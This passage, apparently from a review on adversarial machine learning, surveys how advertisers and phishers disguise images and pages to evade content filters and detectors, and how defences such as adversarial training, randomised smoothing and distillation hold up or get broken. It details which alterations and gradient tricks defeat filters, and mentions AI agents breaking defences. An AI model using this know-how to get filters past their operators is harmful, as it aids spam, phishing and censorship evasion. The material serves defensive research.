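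The researchers still found ways to alter pictures so that they got past both filters and remained recognisable to people. They did this by working out how the filters process an image, without a trained model to copy or a gradient to follow. Unlike phishers and spammers, many people who would use such alterations only want to share political news or commentary that the government forbids, and a more robust filter would make that harder.

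## What attackers are seen to do in practice

The researchers who studied WeChat made their own altered pictures. For *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues looked instead at what advertisers actually post. In 2018 they downloaded about 4 million images from two Chinese platforms that ban pornography, the discussion site Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo. They searched for pornographic pictures that carried an advertisement, usually for a sex app or pornographic videos, and had been altered to get past a filter.

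The 4 million images were too many to check by hand, so a program narrowed them down. It first discarded every picture without text or a QR code, because an advertisement has to tell the viewer where to go. It then cut out the people in each remaining picture and ran a nudity classifier on each cut-out, because advertisers can hide much of a picture but have to leave some nudity visible to attract interest. Finally, it ran the flagged pictures through four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept the 4,353 that at least one detector missed.

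### Alterations that anyone can see

| Alteration | Share of the 4,353 images |
|---|---|
| Adding noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotating it | 24.9% |
| Blurring it | 19.0% |
| Changing the colours | 3.7% |
| Adding a texture, such as a brick wall | 3.0% |
| Making it half-transparent, usually over another picture | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many advertisers combined several alterations, and 816 of the images had at least three. Advertisers also disguised the text. Some replaced the name of the messaging service QQ, whose logo is a penguin, with the Chinese word for "penguin", much as email spammers had misspelled "pills". A common scanning program failed to read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes in the images, but those 595 still worked in WeChat.

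Yuan, Tang and colleagues tested five such alterations, each at four settings, on 250 ordinary pornographic images, using Google's and Yahoo's detectors. A little noise hid many images, and adding more had little further effect. Blurring and transparency had to be strong to work. Turning a picture diagonally made it harder to detect, but turning it by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference. Green-tinted pictures were the hardest to detect and red-tinted ones the easiest, probably because both detectors check for skin colour. An advertiser could discover any of this by trying a few versions of a picture, without a surrogate model or a gradient.

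### What the 35.6 percent measures

Of the 4,353 images, 35.6 percent got past all four detectors. This overstates how often advertisers succeeded, because the collection excludes images that all four detectors caught. If advertisers had also posted 10,000 such images, the share that got past all four would be about 11 percent. The individual detection rates, from 28.5 percent for Clarifai to 39.7 percent for Yahoo, are too low for the same reason.

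The collection also lacks images that the platforms removed before the researchers could download them, which makes the advertisers look more successful than they were. But it lacks some of the best-disguised images too, because the researchers' program did not detect them. In a test, the program missed 38 of 250 known advertisements of this kind.

The largest campaign used 1,325 images and 1,314 accounts over three months, and 1,238 of the images were variants of a single picture. Adding different noise to each copy gives it a new cryptographic hash, as it did for image spammers in 2006. The whole campaign used about 1 percent of the 135,000 accounts previously estimated for a laboratory attack on one picture in which the attacker learns only whether an upload appears.

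By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted such images. On Weibo, 399 of the 472 accounts were still active.

Advertisers probably put more effort into disguising their images on platforms that enforce their rules more strictly. Yuan, Tang and colleagues found 6 disguised images among 80,000 on Twitter, compared with about 1 in 900 on the Chinese platforms. They attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship.

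### A search for invisible changes

Yuan, Tang and colleagues also searched their collection for the kind of adversarial examples researchers make, with almost invisible changes, and found none. To check whether their program could have missed such images, they used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make 200 against Yahoo's model. Yahoo's model passed all 200, but the program flagged 196.

However, they only looked for images that got past all four detectors. Invisible changes don't reliably transfer between detectors, so an image altered to fool one would often have failed to fool the other three, and the search would have excluded it. The result is good evidence that advertisers on these platforms were not commonly using invisible changes that fool every detector. It is weaker evidence about attacks on a single filter, which is all that an advertiser on a single site needs to beat.

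### Phishing pages that detectors missed

Phishers have less freedom to distort a page than advertisers have to distort a picture, because the page has to convince the victim. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors, including PhishIntention and DynaPhish, that compare a page's appearance with known brands. They used 451,514 real phishing pages, collected between July 2021 and July 2023, and 2,500 snapshots of legitimate sites. The phishing addresses came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which gathers reports from security companies, banks and internet providers.

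| Detector | Phishing pages caught | Legitimate pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PhishZoo | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| Phishpedia | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishIntention | 52.7% | 0% |
| VisualPhishNet | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | 30.3% | 26.4% |
| DynaPhish (on a sample of 4,190 phishing pages) | 22.0% | 0% |

Ji and colleagues calculated that the detectors performed 20.7 percent worse than in their developers' tests. Much of the shortfall came from gaps in the detectors' reference lists rather than evasion. The lists covered only 110 of the 270 brands that the pages imitated. Phishpedia caught 74.5 percent of the pages that imitated brands on its list, and 88.0 percent after the researchers added other versions of those brands' logos. A phisher who copied a bank's new logo could therefore have evaded Phishpedia unintentionally.

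To find out what else had gone wrong, Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each detector except DynaPhish. All of these pages imitated brands that the detectors knew. The published breakdown covers the 4,000 pages missed by the four detectors that compare logos. On 40 percent of them, the logo looked much like the genuine one. The rest had visible differences, and these were the most common:

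| Visible difference | Pages out of 4,000 |
|---|---|
| Outdated logo | 458 |
| Logo combined with others | 282 |
| Text added to the image | 281 |
| No logo | 217 |
| Different background behind the logo | 216 |
| Different logo colours | 203 |

Ji and colleagues describe these as evasion strategies, but a page alone doesn't show why a phisher built it that way. A phisher may use an outdated logo to confuse a detector, or because the page is old. The counts show which differences defeat these detectors, but they are much weaker evidence of how often phishers were trying to defeat them.

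The lookalike logos could include adversarial examples, because an invisible change would leave a logo looking genuine. Ji and colleagues suggest that some phishers may be making such changes, partly because many of the logos scored only slightly below the detector's threshold. Of 206 lookalikes they examined that Phishpedia had missed, 190 had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.83, the threshold for a match. But every missed logo scores below the threshold by definition, and a good copy will usually not score far below it. Ordinary resizing or compression could also lower the score slightly.

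### Changes that the researchers added

Ji and colleagues then made altered logos of their own for 110 brands. They used 13 kinds of visible change, mostly based on what they had seen on the phishing pages, and five methods of computing subtle perturbations. They put the altered logos back on the brands' pages and gave the pages deceptive addresses.

| Logo on the page | Caught by Phishpedia | Caught by PhishIntention |
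|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Computed perturbation | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Visible change, all 13 kinds together | 53.0% | 18.6% |
| Logo removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |

Only the visible changes could have been observed in real phishing attacks, because the paper's researchers computed the perturbations themselves. One sentence in the paper wrongly describes both as observed in real attacks.

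The perturbations were less effective than the visible changes, but the comparison somewhat understates what they can do, because Ji and colleagues made them against one model and tested them on others. Roh and colleagues attacked the logo comparison directly and got 88 percent of pages past it. A phisher without a copy of the detector is closer to the situation in Ji and colleagues' test, and would do better to remove the logo.

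### The pages a commercial detector was unsure about

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of gradient attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They also asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand.

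The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues closely examined a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers have used for decades, such as blurred or stretched logos and patterned backgrounds. They found no sign that anyone had used a gradient, but they acknowledge that they can't prove nobody did, so their paper's title is stronger than the evidence supports. Later papers sometimes repeat the claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for it and so isn't independent support.

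The sample may also exclude the most successful attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one commercial detector scores pages by its confidence that they imitate a known brand. It treats high-scoring pages as phishing and low-scoring pages as harmless. Users see the pages that score in between, and the company's staff check those pages later.

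If the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied works in the same way, the 9,000 pages are those that only partly fooled it. Biggio and colleagues argued in 2013 that a sensible attacker pushes the score as low as possible. If a phisher succeeded in doing that, the detector would treat the page as harmless, and nobody checks those pages.

### Filters with several layers

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner Meta, describe how Facebook filters spam. The filter has four layers, which combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers stop large-scale attacks, such as someone sending thousands of test messages. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The filter also delays its result, so a spammer can't easily tell what gave a message away. Most laboratory query attacks assumed a model that immediately returns a result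 for every query.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. A real phisher may well prefer to make 288 more queries and finish sooner. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an attack algorithm.

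Researchers rarely measure that trade-off. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

### What practitioners say

The paper by Apruzzese and colleagues grew out of discussions at a research seminar in July 2022, where Kathrin Grosse presented an extensive survey of machine-learning practitioners. Some had replied "Why do so?" when asked whether they secured their models against attack. Industry attendees at the seminar explained that real attackers guess. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that practitioners have not prioritised defences because the attackers they see use simple tactics.

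Surveys like this are good evidence of where companies spend their effort but poor evidence of whether gradient attacks occur, since a company that doesn't look for them would give the same answer whether or not they happened. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) add in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* that recent interview studies depend on participants' self-assessed understanding of such attacks. They think it would be more useful to find out whether pages that fool a detector also fool people.

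### Whether victims notice

Yuan, Hao and colleagues showed 470 people in the United States screenshots of 15 web pages each and told them some were phishing. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector. Some of the evasive pages were real and came from the collection that Apruzzese and colleagues had published. Yuan and Hao's team made the others by altering phishing pages until they got past a detector the team had trained.

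| Phishing page | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Real page that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |
| Laboratory page with typing errors added | 85% |
| Laboratory page with small images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |

Three of the four laboratory changes made no measurable difference to the victims. People overlooked even large visual changes. Yuan, Hao and colleagues analysed 89 comments about pages with a new background, and only three mentioned the background. Spelling mistakes were much easier to notice. A phisher can therefore make an obvious change to a page without losing many victims, as long as the text stays the same.

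The real evasive pages fooled 37 percent of the people who saw them, compared with 49 percent for ordinary phishing pages. The evasion may not be the cause, because the two groups contained different pages from different years, and the makers of the evasive pages may have been careless. Even at the lower rate, an evasive page is more useful to a phisher than a page that the filter blocks.

Study participants who expect phishing are more suspicious than ordinary users, so Draganovic and colleagues told 126 people only that they were taking a survey about website content. The participants saw screenshots of 18 real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, and rated how far they agreed that each showed a web page of a popular brand. Average agreement was about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and about 4.5 for the most convincing pages. But the question is ambiguous. Someone might agree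 that a screenshot shows a Netflix page because it has the Netflix name on it, without considering whether the page is genuine.

Most of the several hundred pages the company supplied were poorly made, and Draganovic and colleagues deliberately chose a mix of good and bad ones. Their result therefore shows that some evasive pages are very convincing, but the average isn't representative of evasive phishing in general.

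### Does a change have to be invisible?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had argued before most of this evidence appeared that research on defences was solving the wrong problem. One of them was Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method. Most papers on defences assumed that the attacker starts with a given image and may only change it slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked who would actually face that restriction, and distinguished five situations:

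- **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker has to use a given input, and nobody may be able to tell it from the original.
- **Content-preserving change.** The attacker has to use a given input, but any change is allowed that keeps its content.
- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker can submit anything that looks real to a person.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker can submit anything that contains the necessary content, such as a working piece of malware.
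- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker can submit anything at all.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues' main example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. The streamer has to show that particular match but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with this to watch for free. The researchers report that people already use such tricks. Similarly, someone who posts an intimate picture to harass a former partner has to keep the person recognisable but doesn't have to hide that the picture has been altered.

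Later observations fit this argument well. The advertisers on Tieba could use any picture that was sufficiently pornographic, so their problem was content-constrained. A phishing page has to be non-suspicious, but the victim rarely has the genuine page open to compare. Neither attacker needs an input that is indistinguishable from an original. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise says it is unclear how the usual threat model applies to image classifiers in actual use.

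Gilmer, Adams and colleagues exempt earlier work on spam and malware from their criticism because it had realistic reasons for limiting what the attacker could do. They also accept that small perturbations are worth studying for reasons other than security. But they ask researchers who claim a security benefit to name at least one plausible attacker who would have to follow the experiment's rules.

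### Worst-case tests as an early warning

One reply is that defenders shouldn't wait for attackers to adopt a technique. If a tiny change can defeat a filter, its operator would rather learn this in the laboratory than after a spammer exploits it. Biggio and Roli argued the same after the experience with image spam. The observations on Tieba don't refute this argument, because they describe what advertisers did in 2018, not what they could do later.

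Failing the usual test reveals a real weakness, but a filter that passes may still be easy to evade with crude changes, because the test covers only the worst case within a set limit on how much each pixel can change. Turning a photograph by 45 degrees changes most of its pixels, many by far more than the 8 or 16 grey levels that a typical experiment allows. A filter could withstand every perturbation within that limit and still miss the rotated picture. Yuan, Tang and colleagues expected existing defences to do worse against the advertisements than against ordinary adversarial examples, because the advertisements differ more from the original pictures.

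### Cheaper tools

Attackers might also start using gradients once doing so is cheap enough. The computation is already cheap enough. Juuti and colleagues needed $0.60 worth of queries for one adversarial image, and good surrogate models are free to download.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, doubts that computation was ever the obstacle. In a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, he says the main expense is engineering, because criminals need a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable pattern. If he is right, cheaper queries will have little effect, and the larger change could come from cheaper software development. Once somebody has built such a tool, other criminals can use it without understanding gradients.

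Push Security's *Visual obfuscation* describes ready-made phishing kits that can make almost unlimited visible changes to a page's layout, background, logo and colours. The company sells protection against phishing, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious, but such kits would explain many of the differences that Ji and colleagues found.

An attacker can also automate the search for a weakness without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might make random changes and keep the ones that work best. Xu and colleagues had earlier beaten two PDF detectors in much the same way. Attackers who don't compute gradients may therefore still be using automated methods rather than working by hand.

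### Attacks that nobody records

The hardest objection to answer is that successful attacks leave no record. Nearly all the evidence depends on someone noticing an attack. Ji and colleagues visited addresses that people had reported, and an incident reaches a database only if someone recognises it and writes about it. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. The researchers knew about these messages only because recipients had recognised them as phishing and reported them.

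The harm from a gradient attack is usually visible even if the method isn't. A victim of phishing loses money, and a user who sees a pornographic picture on a discussion site may report it. The operator can then look up the score that the filter gave the page or picture, but can't easily tell whether a low score came from an attack or an ordinary mistake.

Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods that could tell whether an attacker used gradients. Lookalike logos would be a good place to start, because an investigator can often get the genuine logo that the phisher copied. Subtracting the genuine logo from the lookalike gives the perturbation, which the investigator can compare with the gradient of a model that the phisher might have used. For a logo of 100 by 100 pixels, with 30,000 colour values, a random perturbation would typically have a similarity to the gradient of about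 0.006, where 1 is a perfect match. A perturbation computed from that gradient should have a far higher similarity.

The investigator would have to line up the two images exactly and guess the right model, since Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks are almost at right angles. Compression could erase part of the evidence, so a low similarity would not rule out an attack, but a high one would be hard to explain any other way. Ji and colleagues have published their phishing-page screenshots, including the 6,000 that detectors missed, so other researchers could try this on real cases.

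## How well defences hold under test

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples but did not show that it became harder to fool. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, developed the idea into the defence that has held up best. They described adversarial training as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

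θ stands for the model's weights, L is the loss, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, such as all changes of up to 8 grey levels per value. The inner step searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on each training picture. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed pictures.

The three-pixel filter from the first section can illustrate one round. It multiplies the pixels by (2, −1, 4), adds the results and subtracts 3. The image (0.6, 0.3, 0.8) scores 1.1, so the filter blocks it. If each pixel can change by up to 0.2, the lowest-scoring version is (0.4, 0.5, 0.6), which scores −0.3 and passes. The outer step raises this version's score by adding a small multiple of its pixel values, here 0.2, to the weights and 0.2 to the constant. The weights become (2.08, −0.9, 4.12) and the constant becomes −2.8. The altered image now scores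 0.05, so the filter blocks it.

The same adjustment also raises the score of every other picture, because pixel values are never negative. Training on harmless pictures pushes their scores back down, but it can't always lower them enough without undoing the adjustment. This is one way adversarial training can make a filter less accurate on ordinary uploads.

### Finding the worst perturbation

No simple formula gives the worst perturbation for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues searched for it with projected gradient descent, starting from a random point within the limit. On CIFAR-10, they took seven steps of 2 grey levels each. To check whether the search was missing much worse perturbations, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The restarts found different perturbations that did about the same amount of damage.

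Training against the one-step fast gradient sign method worked badly when the permitted changes were large. The network learned to classify the narrow range of examples this method produces, but had no resistance to attacks that take repeated steps. Small networks trained against these stronger attacks sometimes put every picture in the same class.

The trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on what the attacker had:

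| Attack, with changes of up to 8 grey levels | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| 20 gradient steps | 45.8% |
| 7 steps on a copy with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
| 7 steps on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The last row is encouraging for a site that keeps its filter secret, because an attacker with an ordinary surrogate had almost no success. The attacker's examples transferred well only when the surrogate had also been adversarially trained. But the experiment is much older than the CLIP-based attacks of Nie and colleagues, so a secret filter may be less safe now.

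### What the training costs

Adversarial training has to run an attack again for every batch of pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that producing a robust network takes 3 to 30 times the normal training time.

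Wang and colleagues avoided much of the computation that adversarial training usually requires by training mostly on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. This let them train a network with a billion weights on more than a billion images.

Training with one-step attacks throughout takes even less computation but is unreliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method in which the network loses its resistance to stronger attacks in about half of training runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded, and a small network classified 50.45 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack, though a slower multi-step method did better.

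### The current records

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, tests them all with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three use gradients and one uses only queries. The table combines RobustBench's results with those of two papers. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Images and permitted change | Classifier | Correct, unaltered | Correct, under attack |
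|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 grey levels | Best in the ranking | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4 grey levels | Best in Bunzel's survey of the ranking | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4 grey levels | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

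The survey *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found in July 2026 that the newest model in RobustBench dated from 2024, so the records have stood for some time. The score listed there for Mądry and colleagues is only slightly below the one they reported in 2017. This is good evidence for their method, since the scores of most defences from that period fell much further under later attacks.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million artificial pictures, and doubt that more training of this kind would improve results much. Extrapolating from smaller runs, they predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 percent. Reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. In a small test, people also scored about 90 percent on the attacked pictures, because changes of up to 8 grey levels had left roughly a tenth of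 these small pictures no longer looking like what their labels said.

The ranking is less useful for comparing training methods because its entries differ in size, computing budget and use of artificial images. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) adds that training on very large sets of artificial images can make robustness estimates too high.

### Accuracy on ordinary pictures

In the table, the best defended CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the undefended one. This understates how much accuracy is lost to the defence, because the defended network is larger and had the 300 million extra pictures. Bunzel compared 184 defended networks with undefended ones. About half of the comparisons used an undefended network of a similar design, and the rest, including all those on ImageNet, used one of the same design. On average, the defended networks were 7.6 points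 less accurate on CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 8 grey levels, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how many uploads attackers alter. An undefended network of the design that Mądry and colleagues used classifies 95.2 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, 7.9 points more than the defended one. If the undefended network gets every attacked picture wrong, the defended one gets 45.8 percent of them right, and all mistakes are equally harmful, then the defence is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than about 15 percent of all uploads in this way. Researchers have not observed gradient attacks on anything like that scale.

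A site that cares much more about the harmful images its filter misses than the harmless ones it blocks could accept the loss of accuracy even if attacks were less frequent. The benchmarks sort pictures into at least ten classes, so they don't show how much of that loss would come from blocking harmless uploads.

### Guarantees from random noise

All of these results come from attacks, and a better attack could lower them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the network's answer. RobustBench lists one such network for CIFAR-10. Its proof covers 32.24 percent of the test pictures, and the best known attack leaves 32.64 percent correct, so a better attack could lower that figure by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the network classifies only 44.73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly.

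Randomised smoothing is a method that works with any classifier, including a large one. The filter adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the answer that wins most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out exactly how much protection this gives in 2019. If an answer wins with probability p when the noise has a standard deviation of σ, no perturbation can change a two-way decision as long as its L2 norm is below

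σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function from the theorem about spheres. The formula works because moving the picture slightly shifts its cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the decision boundary is straight and at right angles to the movement, and a perturbation of size r moves the picture r/σ standard deviations closer to a boundary that was Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations away.

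For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is only 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. The guarantee doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, a change with an L2 norm of 1.73. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values that Falconsai's filter reads, the guarantee covers less than half a grey level for each. To cover the perturbations that fooled AlexNet (a norm of about 2.5) at the same p, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.07, which is more than the range from black to white.

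The filter also has to estimate p by sampling. If the classifier gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies, the site can be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises to only 0.95. Each upload takes a thousand or more runs of the classifier. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49 percent of pictures at a radius of 0.5.

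A certificate shows that a decision is stable, but the decision can still be wrong. If the filter classifies a rotated pornographic picture as harmless with high confidence, it can certify that error too.

### Defensive distillation

Defences that looked stronger than adversarial training have mostly failed when somebody attacked them properly. Defensive distillation is one example. Its designers trained one network, then used that network's probabilities as the labels for a second one. Only during training, they divided the networks' outputs by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities.

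Suppose the temperature is 100 and the correct label leads by 500. During training, the lead is divided by the temperature and counts as 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3 percent. Without that division it counts as 500, and the other label's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. A graphics processor normally rounds this to zero. The gradient is then also zero, and an attack that follows it stops at once, even though the picture may be no further from the decision boundary than before.

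Earlier attacks had succeeded 95 percent of the time on ordinary networks but only 0.5 percent of the time on distilled ones. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried. Their preferred attack ignores the probabilities and minimises

max(Z(correct label) − highest other Z, 0)

where Z is a label's output before the conversion. This difference still has a usable gradient when the probabilities are stuck at 0 and 1. The flat score that hindered Biggio and colleagues in 2013 had much the same cause.

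The choice of formula affects how often attacks succeed, even against a network with no defence. In 1,000 attacks on such a network, Carlini and Wagner's formula succeeded every time when it used the outputs, but only 78 or 79 percent of the time when it used the probabilities. A developer who tested the network with the second version would have thought it noticeably more robust than it was.

### Hidden gradients

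Distillation hid the gradient by making the score flat, and other defences hide it by making the score change in steps. If the three-pixel filter rounds each pixel to one decimal place before scoring, brightening the first pixel from 0.60 to 0.61 no longer changes the score, so the measured gradient is zero. But changing the pixel from 0.6 to 0.4 still lowers the score by 0.4.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem obfuscated gradients in 2018. To get around rounding, they keep it when computing the score but ignore it when computing the gradient. Roh and colleagues did much the same to defeat the step function in a phishing detector. If a defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues credit the 2018 paper with breaking eight defences and a 2020 paper with breaking thirteen. They count more than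 thirty published defences in total that later work showed to be ineffective.

An attack designed around a particular defence in this way is called an adaptive attack. AutoAttack is not adaptive, though it catches many weak defences anyway. Four published methods in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking keep between 0 and 1.35 percent accuracy under it. Others do better until someone adapts the attack:

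| Defence | Correct under AutoAttack | Correct under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal features. When its developers added it to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, accuracy under attack appeared to rise from 73.71 to 75.28 percent. Under the adaptive attack, the combination is slightly less accurate than the original network alone. Bunzel's survey still reports 75.28 percent. The best ImageNet model in the survey also uses MeanSparse, so its reported accuracy of 62.12 percent under attack may be too high as well.

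RobustBench's maintainers argue that a standard test can estimate robustness accurately in most cases if it excludes certain kinds of model. They point out that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised, so they flag results in the ranking that look unreliable and accept better attacks from outside contributors.

### A defence broken three times

Flawed evaluations still get through peer review. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence that a leading security conference accepted. The defence's evaluation code used an approximate gradient where the real one would have worked. Carlini changed one line to use the real gradient, and the model's accuracy fell to zero.

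The developers responded with a new component that rounded its input. This time the evaluation omitted the approximation it needed, and Carlini broke the defence by adding it to one line of code. The developers then sent a third version with about 300 changed lines, but the defence stopped working when he disabled one of those lines.

The reviewers could have noticed the problem without running any code. The paper reported an accuracy above 60 percent on handwritten digits when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, and no classifier can then get more than about 10 percent right, because there are ten digits. Mądry and colleagues had made the same point about another paper in 2017. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94 percent) than without one (83 percent), which means its attacks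 were less effective than leaving the pictures unchanged.

Carlini is not surprised by another broken defence, but he complains that he still has to find mistakes that hundreds of people could have found.

### Is evaluation getting harder?

Published defences are often hard to check because their code does not run. Carlini, Rando and colleagues selected 211 defence papers with published code and could reproduce only 46. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours' work, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions.

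*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can break defences. Its final version reports that a combination of agents broke 87 percent of defences rewritten as exercises, but 37 percent of those in the original research code. In the first version, from March 2025, the best single agent broke 21 percent of the defences in the original code. Newer agents are much better at long programming tasks than these 2025 models, so routine checks by AI may soon catch mistakes like the ones Carlini found. The same agents would also help someone attacking a filter.

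In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that research has moved on to language models before solving the easier problem of small perturbations. When perturbations are limited, anyone can check whether an attack stayed within the limit and changed the label. It is much harder to define which requests a language model should refuse, or to search for the worst possible text. Filters that answer in words pose some of the same difficulty, so the high score of Qu and colleagues' PerspectiveVision under attack is hard to interpret.

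### Do these defences help against visible changes?

Resistance to one kind of small change carries over to others. Wang and colleagues trained their network only against L-infinity changes of 4 grey levels. It still classified 70.4 percent of pictures correctly when the attacker had an L2 budget of 2, and 46.7 percent when the attacker had an L1 budget of 75.

Those budgets are much smaller than the changes real attackers make. An L1 budget of 75 can turn only 25 black pixels white, and even a small sticker over a face or a logo covers more than that. Mądry and colleagues found that a digit network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded the size it had trained on. A good RobustBench score is therefore weak evidence that a network can handle rotated or partly covered pictures, though the network might cope better with faint noise.

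The min-max problem also allows large changes. S, the set of allowed changes, could include every rotation, and the inner step could try 36 angles and pick the worst for training. S could also include stickers, tints and textures. Training this way would prepare a filter for the tricks its developers know about, but an attacker who sees one trick fail can try another.

A sensible test therefore includes tricks that the developers left out of training. Stimberg and colleagues built such a test in 2023, in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*. They altered ImageNet pictures in 22 visible ways meant to imitate attempts to evade content filters, such as overlaying text or another picture, and reserved three of these for testing. These alterations are much closer to what Yuan, Tang and colleagues saw on Tieba than changes limited to 8 grey levels are.

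### Measures around the model

An operator can also make evasion harder without changing the classifier. The drawbacks below are calculated for the invented site from the first section, which receives 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless images.

**Rejecting unfamiliar inputs.** A second program can hold back any upload that doesn't resemble the training data. This works best against crude attacks, such as most of the phishing pages that confused a commercial detector in July 2022. It is weaker against an attacker who knows about the check. A 2017 paper described attacks that got past ten such detectors. A program that wrongly rejects 1 percent of harmless images would hold back 100 of them on the invented site, as many as there are harmful images in total. It would probably make this mistake most often with paintings and other unusual pictures.

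Combining detectors can catch more disguised images. The best of four detectors missed about 60 percent of the disguised advertisements from Tieba and Weibo, while 35.6 percent got past all four. If the detectors' mistakes had been independent, at most 22 percent would have got past all four, so disguises that fool one detector evidently tend to fool the others. Combining detectors can also increase false positives. Four detectors that each block 2 percent of harmless images could together block as many as 800 of the 10,000.

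**Limiting queries.** Hiding scores and closing accounts makes it very hard to estimate a gradient from uploads, but the transfer attacks of Juuti and colleagues typically needed too few queries for a limit to stop them. These measures don't themselves block harmless images, but they make it harder for honest users to learn why the filter wrongly blocked their pictures.

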